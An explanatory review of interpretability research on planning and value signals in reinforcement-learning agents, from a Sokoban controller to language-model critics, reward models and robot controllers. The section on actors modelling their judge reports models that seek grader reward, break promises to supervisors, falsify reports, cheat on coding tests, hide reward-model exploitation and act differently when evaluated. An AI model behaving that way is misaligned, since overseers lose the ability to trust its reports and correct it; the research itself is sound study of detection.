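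Probes that were also given the eight neighbouring squares performed barely better, so the network seems to store each part of the plan on the square where it will happen. Bush and colleagues could therefore draw the plan as arrows on the board and watch it develop. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at once. In one level, the arrows first followed a short corridor where the character could not have got behind the box to make the last push, then switched to a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the controller wait for five steps, the plan became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

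The network also formed plausible plans in levels unlike those it had trained on, including some with six boxes and some with no character on the board. This is evidence that it had not simply memorised solutions.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the arrows controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without interference, the controller took the short route. They then edited the activations at selected squares:

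new activations = old activations + w

Here w is the probe's list of weights for the value the researchers wanted. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the controller solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar size. They tested each type of intervention on 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

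| Layer edited | Character took the long route | Same, random vectors | Box took the long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The arrows also changed after an edit at a few squares, and the network usually built a new plan that followed the long route. The results for random vectors varied widely, and some of those vectors may have worked just by disrupting the short route. The trained probes still did much better, especially in the third layer.

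These levels were simple, and edits had less effect in harder ones. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested their probes on difficult Sokoban levels by trying to change the controller's action at individual steps. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often an edit based on it had the intended effect. In the last column, an edit is successful if it worked for at least one of the alternative directions or choices.

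| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the character | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target will get a box next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe could thus predict the character's path fairly well, while edits based on the probe rarely changed that path. The network seems to plan mainly the boxes' movements, and the character's path largely follows from them. This may explain why Bush and colleagues could redirect the character so easily, since in their levels it was walking to the boxes and not yet pushing one.

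The plan also helped to explain why the controller often walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although each step carried a penalty of 0.1. At the start of these circles, the box probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments when the controller was not circling. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during the circles, compared with 0.60 without circling. Giving the controller six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. Circling therefore seems to give the controller extra ticks to improve its plan before it makes an irreversible push.

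### Why probes and autoencoders were not enough

These experiments showed that the network had a plan and used it, but they didn't show which weights produced the plan. A probe adds up activations from many channels, and some of those activations may only be correlated with the plan. The probe can give the same output whether the network found a route by search or by a simple rule.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and found readable features, such as targets without boxes and the next move, but individual channels already contained all of them. The autoencoder features for the next move had F1 scores 5.9 percentage points lower on average than those of the channels.

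In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) therefore directly examined all 96 channels (32 in each layer) and the weights between them. In 59 channels, which they called path channels, high activations marked the future route of a box or the character. For example, one channel might be active on every square from which a box will move right. Some path channels covered roughly the next ten steps and others later ones, so the network could plan to push two boxes over the same square in different directions at different times.

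To check these labels, they erased what selected channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recalculate those channels from the current image. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

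Editing the box channels changed the controller's action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with at most 82.5% for the earlier box probe. Editing the character's channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The remaining failures are partly due to the test, which included moments when the character was pushing a box and these channels did not control its movement.

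### How the network builds and chooses a route

The filters in the DRC's convolutional memory layers, called kernels, cover a three-by-three block of squares, so each application can move information by only one square. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that many kernels extend a route one square at a time.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is on square 7, so the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6. Kernels that respond to the image first activate the "right" channel on square 1, next to the box, and on square 6, next to the target. The extension kernels then add squares 2 and 5 in one round and squares 3 and 4 in the next, which joins the two parts. Extending the route only from the box would take five rounds instead of two.

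Other kernels let a route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so the route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops the route from growing through them.

The same kernels let the network abandon a dead end. If a route runs into a wall, they carry negative activation back along it, which weakens the earlier squares and lets another direction take over. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tested this in 512 levels, at moments when a planned step had lost more than half its activation next to a square with negative activation. Making the negative value positive stopped the planned step from weakening in 85.1% of cases for the channels that cover later steps and 48.9% for the short-term channels, which cover the next few. They expected the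 lower figure because negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses.

One of those uses is choosing between directions. The short-term channel for each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others on the same square. As a simplified example, suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and in each round a channel's new activation is 1.5 times its old activation minus the other's, with a minimum of 0. After one round they are 0.4 and 0.15, and after two rounds they are 0.45 and 0, so only "down" is still active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within about two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

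To turn the plan into an action, the box channels pass their route to the character's channels, which also find a path for the character to reach the box. Four other channels pick out the next move at the character's square, and another four spread that move across the whole grid, where the final layers can read it. Editing these last four channels changed the action as intended 99.7% of the time.

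This explanation goes further than most because it traces information from the image through specific weights to the action. The researchers found similar path channels and extension kernels in four other networks they trained separately, and most of those networks also had the competition between directions.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels. They also do not know why the controller sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first. Moving the character by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the plan for no apparent reason.

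### Whether the network evaluates its plans

The network clearly rejects some routes that cannot work. This meets Bush and colleagues' requirement that a controller evaluate plans by predicting their consequences, at least for consequences like hitting a wall. A stricter test is whether the network compares two workable routes by the reward they would earn, and the evidence suggests it does not.

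Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues looked for separate values for competing plans and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing the values of several plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found that the network represents competing routes side by side, and suggested that the activations in the path channels work somewhat like Q-values. Obstacles lower the activation for a direction, and the network chooses the direction with the highest activation.

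But these activations do not measure reward. Each step lowers the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, yet the activations do not reflect a route's length. The network normally chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues showed this with a level that had routes of 7 and 13 squares. When they set the network's memory so that both routes needed two more squares to be complete, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

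In ordinary levels, "choose the route that connects first" and "choose the shortest route" nearly always lead to the same route. As with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, the difference appeared only when experimenters tested cases where the two lead to different routes. The difference was harmless here, but it shows that a network can plan effectively with a rule that only approximates its training objective.

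Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. Whether the term fits depends on what counts as optimising. The network builds several routes, removes those that fail and settles on one, which resembles search. But it selects the route by the strength of local activations, and nobody has found it calculating how much reward each complete route would bring.

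### Where the value head fits in

The plan is in the shared layers, before the network splits into policy and value heads. Researchers have traced in detail how the plan leads to an action, but they have barely examined how it affects the value estimate.

The main evidence comes from a probe that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained to predict the value head's output from the memory layers. The probe explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation, depending on the layer, when given activations from the whole board, and 95.2% to 99.5% when given activations averaged over all squares. The value estimate therefore seems to depend mainly on how much of something is on the board, not on where it is. Both groups led by Taufeeque suspect that the network roughly counts the squares in its plan.

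The number of planned squares would be a good guide to value. The discount factor in training was 0.97, so the reward of 10 for finishing is worth about 4.1 at the start if the character finishes on the 30th step, and about 3.0 if it finishes on the 40th. Each step also carries a penalty of 0.1, which adds up over a longer plan. But a probe can find this relationship even if the value head calculates its output differently. A direct test would add or remove planned squares in the path channels, far from the character, and check whether the value changes by the predicted amount while the next action stays the same.

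If the suspicion is right, the DRC's value head depends on the plan, whereas AlphaZero uses its value head to choose moves. The DRC's design supports part of this. Its last memory layer feeds back into the first, but the value head's output does not return to any of the layers that build the plan, so it cannot make the trained network choose one route over another. The value head still influenced those layers during training, through the actor's advantage estimates and its own errors.

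Leela's forgotten puzzles show a similar separation between the policy and value heads. Researchers have not traced how the value head computes its estimate in either network, so a detailed account of planning can still leave the value head almost entirely unexplained.

### Beyond a small grid

Sokoban suits this kind of analysis unusually well. Each square of the board has its own position in the network's memory layers, a push affects only nearby squares, and the rules are the same everywhere. *Model-Free Planning* suggests that this match between the board and the memory layers helped the network learn something like a world model. It also let researchers label a channel "push right" by comparing it with the board, which would be much harder if the network mixed all positions.

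The plan-building mechanism also works on larger boards. The final layers accept only the original board size, so Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues replaced them with a small probe that chose the same action as the original layers 77.9% of the time. Without further training of the memory layers, the controller solved 64 of 484 levels larger than the original 10 by 10 in both dimensions. In the same collections, it solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original size. Many of these levels were difficult for people too.

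Larger levels also provided a strong test of the explanation. The original network solved zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, because the activations faded as the route grew. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used their understanding of the mechanism to predict a repair. They multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the route by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. Raising the weights further could make the activations chaotic.

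There is less evidence that other networks plan in the same way. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained a network with 3.07 million weights and no memory. A probe could read the network's future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, but the network had to rebuild its plan from the image at every step and could not improve it over time. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a similar network and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose controller can learn to plan in an environment without such a convenient structure.

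Leela, a chess network with a different design and about 85 times the size of the Sokoban controller, is the best available comparison. It also stores information about future moves on the squares involved. But a chessboard is another small grid, and Jenner and colleagues explained only some of Leela's connections, whereas Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected every memory channel in the Sokoban controller. Even for the smaller network, knowing the mechanism does not make every decision predictable. In one simple level, the controller keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target.

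## Language models and robot controllers trained with reinforcement learning

Developers train language models with the same kinds of actor and critic that they use for game controllers. In Sokoban the reward comes from fixed rules, but a language model's reward often comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model can be as hard to interpret as the actor that learns from its scores.

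### Actor, critic and reward model

In PPO training, the language model is the actor. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setup, in which the reward is zero until the answer is complete, when a reward model or an automatic checker scores the whole answer. The critic estimates this final score from an unfinished answer. It is typically a separate network that starts as a copy of the language model or the reward model, with a new output layer that gives a single number.

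The actor's training objective is

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises the actor for moving too far from that model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. If the model would solve the problem 60% of the time from its current position, the correct value of that position is 0.6. A step that raises the chance of success to 90% has an advantage of 0.3.

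Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain how a reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. Training usually fits its scores r to the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Scores of 3 and 1 for two answers predict that 88% of people would prefer the first, and so do scores of 103 and 101. As with Q-values, the difference between two scores is easier to interpret than either score alone.

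The reward model scores a finished answer, and the critic predicts that score while the answer is still being written. If the critic's estimate rises when an answer begins with a bulleted list, the list may improve the answer, the reward model may score lists too highly, or the critic may be wrong. Telling these explanations apart requires inspecting both networks.

### Training without a critic

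Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the normalized rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 1.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
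| First | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Second | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Training makes the first and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely. If only the first answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about 1.73, so the credit an answer gets depends on the others in its group. If all four had been wrong, every advantage would have been 0.

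This makes the training process easier to explain, because anyone with a record of the rewards can recompute the advantages exactly, and there are no critic errors to trace. But it does little to simplify the finished model, since a PPO-trained language model also runs without its critic. Any reward model used in training still needs explaining.

GRPO also gives less information about individual steps. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that GRPO weighs every token in a chain of reasoning equally, although choosing the right lemma for a proof may matter more than a token needed only for grammar. If the model had made a mistake in the first answer above and later corrected it, the mistake and the correction would both get an advantage of +1. An accurate critic would have shown the expected reward falling at the mistake and rising at the correction.

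### Testing the critic on reasoning steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how accurate such critics are. They trained two language models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on maths problems. A language model can restart from any point in a text, so they measured the true value of a partial solution by sampling 256 continuations and counting how many reached the correct answer.

For the larger model on MATH, a set of competition problems, the PPO critic often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never succeeded and low values to ones that almost always succeeded. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the measured value started low and rose to about 65% during training. In another test, the researchers sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did this only slightly more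 often than the 20% expected by chance.

Yet the critics explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, which would normally indicate good training. To see how both results can be true, suppose the model solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 for every step of an easy problem and 0.05 for every step of a hard one explains 81% of the variation in reward, but it cannot rank two steps in the same solution. The wildfire critics had a similar weakness.

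The critic's errors also grew as solutions got longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised early steps, which resemble the training data, and could not generalise to the more varied later ones.

Most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so some of the ranking errors were probably harmless. The researchers also replaced the critic with direct measurement, a method they call VinePPO. For each step, VinePPO samples nine continuations by default and uses their average reward as the value. It identified the best of the five steps far more often than the critic did, so the differences between steps were still large enough to detect. VinePPO also produced more accurate models than PPO, although the two methods differed only in how they estimated values. It matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for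 the larger one, even though each round of training took longer.

These measured values are also easier to interpret than a critic's output. A value of 7/9 means that seven of nine continuations succeeded, and there is no value network to explain. Researchers can measure a finished model the same way, even if it was trained without a critic.

### Value signals inside the actor

A language model may also estimate its chance of success internally, even if it was trained without a critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a capable model may store information about value, because the best policy under an objective like SAC's depends on the action values. The model's action probabilities reveal only the differences between those values, so researchers have looked in its activations for signs of expected reward.

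*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama 3 70B learned a small game from the text of its prompt. In each round, the model chose left or right twice and got a reward only after the second choice. Its weights never changed, yet it often found the best strategy within 30 rounds. A Q-learning formula predicted its choices better than one based only on immediate rewards.

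The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and compared the features with the temporal-difference errors of the Q-learning formula. The best match, in the 34th of 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58. Setting this feature to zero made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner. In a second task, the model predicted the moves of a Q-learning program in a grid. Removing four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made its predictions much worse, while removing four unrelated features had little effect.

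This is causal evidence that the features help the model learn from rewards in its prompt. The features differ from the temporal-difference errors in PPO, which a training program uses to change weights. Demircan and colleagues found similar signals when the model learned the layout of a graph without rewards, so the features may belong to a more general mechanism for prediction.

Xu and colleagues looked for value information in language models trained with reinforcement learning. They trained a small probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model would answer correctly, then removed the probe's least important inputs. Fewer than 1% of the activations were enough for this prediction, and the researchers call these "value neurons". They scored the probe by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where 50% is chance. Before the model had written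 anything, the probe averaged 67% across four models and two benchmarks. Ranking questions by length alone scored 62%, and for one model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks.

Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested. Removing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Recall of facts was tested for only one of those layers, and it hardly changed.

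The neurons matter for reasoning, but perhaps not because they encode value. A small disturbance has more chances to cause a mistake in a long solution than in a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with those with unusually large activations.

They also found "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicts how much a paragraph of reasoning changes the chance of success. The name comes from the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. When a probe on these neurons chose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each point, three models averaged 72.3% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

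Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, tested more directly what a value signal does. They wrote conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. They averaged the change in Qwen3-8B's activations from just before the text met the rule to just after, and called the resulting direction in activation space the value axis.

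On competition maths problems, activations moved down this axis when the model was about to abandon an approach. Pushing them up made the model backtrack less and express more confidence, while pushing them down had the opposite effects. On programming problems, pushing them up made its solutions shorter, with fewer comments.

The axis behaves more like a state value than an action value. It affects whether the model continues with its approach, but raising it on one of several options in a prompt did not make the model choose that option. Unlike the value head of the Sokoban network, it influences what the trained model does next.

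Preference training can change this signal in unintended ways. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word from a list. The word then had the highest value among the options in 36.2% of tests, up from 21%. When the researchers asked some of these copies to use their preferred word in names in a program, the copies also wrote fewer comments, as if the word had made them more confident in the code. Most of the experiments used one fairly small model, and another way of constructing the axis might give a different direction.

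*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) presents POISE, a method that trains a small probe on the actor's activations to predict the expected reward for a prompt. Training uses this prediction as the baseline, with no separate value network. Because the critic then depends partly on the actor's activations, the two can no longer be explained independently.

Linear probes can become less reliable at predicting a model's success as the model reasons for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that, for one model using extensive reasoning, a linear probe ranked successes above failures 64% of the time, while a probe that could detect more complicated patterns did so 76% of the time.

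### What reward models score

Christian and colleagues gave ten open-source reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each model to score every possible one-token answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model. High-scoring answers in one model included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder".

The reward models' scores often differed, even between models from the same developer. The models tended to score common words too highly, and they gave low scores to words for some groups of people, including Black people, Jews and gay people. Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores may be a side effect of training the models to penalise harmful text, because such words often appear in hateful sentences.

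An exhaustive search like this can reveal a bias that nobody thought to test for. But reward models rarely score one-word answers, so their ranking of these answers may not predict how they score a full paragraph. The researchers also searched for longer token sequences with high and low scores, and found similar biases in them.

Some of these differences come from the pretraining of the language model on which a reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, and finds consistent differences in the values they favour. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A developer who inspected only that data would miss this influence.

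Other biases concern style. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user as qualities that can raise a score without improving the answer. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find and reduce these biases. *SteerRM* (2026) compares pairs of responses with different formatting, identifies the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them without retraining the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score comes from a few readable features.

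This resembles splitting a Q-value by type of reward, except that the parts come from learned features instead of a list the developer wrote. The features explain the score of a finished answer, but they do not show whether the actor has learned to produce them deliberately or which of them it would pursue in a new situation.

### When the actor models its judge

An actor can learn to give good answers or to predict what its grader will reward. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, just as going to the coin and moving right looked the same in CoinRun's training levels. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

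They changed these beliefs by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Putting the same claims in a prompt might not have worked, because a capable model could recognise the test. For each comparison they trained two copies of a model. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a coding style f and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The result is

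gap = log odds of f when the grader rewards f − log odds of f when the other authority wants f

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The documents need to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might also treat it as the users' preference.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in most cases, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

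They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against every other authority. This increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

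In another experiment, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise and the gap calculated from the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

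Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time. It became honest after fine-tuning on documents that described a grader that rewards honesty, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. The results were similar on a second honesty test, which involved falsifying reports.

The method also detected models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

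The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Flaws in the documents could favour one authority overall, but they would not easily explain why the same documents had a larger effect on later checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints had learned the documents better, and concluded that this did not explain the change.

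A reward-seeking language model partly combines choosing and judging, because it predicts how a judge will respond and uses that prediction to choose an action. In CoinRun, by contrast, the critic's forecasts did not affect the trained actor's moves. Removing the critic from training, as GRPO does, would not prevent a language model from learning to predict a judge's response.

To explain this actor, researchers would need to know what it predicts the grader will reward. This can differ from what the grader actually rewards, so inspecting the real reward model would not be enough. For example, the fine-tuned o3 checkpoints acted on the preferences of a grader that existed only in invented documents.

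Højmark and colleagues measured o3's behaviour and did not locate this prediction inside the model. They cite Anthropic's results on Claude Fable 5, where probes found different internal representations for training tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the model was using that representation.

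Jiang and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to behave differently when it detects an evaluation. After that training, prompts that signalled an evaluation scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on the value axis than ordinary prompts. This may be because the model associates evaluations with reward, or simply because evaluations have clearer criteria for success.

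Researchers can practise finding such behaviour on a model whose aim they already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it does so. However, an actor can also get high reward through habits that involve no representation of a grader, so high reward alone is not a sign of reward-seeking.

### Steering robot models

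Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for interpretable features in two of these models, OpenVLA and π₀-FAST. Neither model had a critic, so the study covers only actors.

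Part of each layer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ fᵢ(x) × wᵢ

Only the activation fᵢ changes with the input x; the vector wᵢ is fixed. Häon and colleagues call each wᵢ a "value vector", a term unrelated to expected reward. They interpreted each vector by finding the words it makes most likely. Although the models output only robot actions, many vectors corresponded to readable concepts, such as "slow" or "up". To steer a model, they selected 10 or 20 vectors with a common theme and fixed their activations at a chosen level.

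In simulated tests of OpenVLA on ten tasks that involve moving several objects, activating "fast" vectors made the arm move 27.7% further per step on average than activating "slow" vectors. The size of the effect varied widely between settings. Activating "up" vectors in the later layers raised the arm far more than activating them in the early layers.

They also tested π₀-FAST on a real robot arm, after training it on demonstrations that varied in height and speed but weren't labeled for either. In the first task, the arm moved a toy penguin into a basket. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, but the "high" vectors made little difference. In the second task, the arm moved a toy seal onto a plate. The "slow" vectors produced the smallest predicted movements, but the "fast" vectors made little difference. The robot carried out only the unsteered actions in that task, so the test doesn't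 show how a steered robot would have moved. Adding words like "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

These interventions show that the features can influence actions, which a list of associated words could not show. They don't show that the models normally use the features to choose a speed or height, because the experimenters set the activations to levels that might not occur in ordinary use. Measurements of height and speed also don't show whether steering made the robot better at its tasks.

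In a robot model with a learned value function, the same intervention could test whether the "slow" features affect both the choice of action and the value estimate. Suppose a finished task earns 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and slower movement delays completion from 40 steps to 50. The correct value at the start falls from about 6.7 to 6.1. Experimenters could activate the "slow" features, record the action and the value estimate, and compare the new estimate with the discounted return the slower robot earns. If the arm slowed down but the estimate stayed at 6.7, the features would be affecting the actor, but the critic's estimate would not reflect the delay.
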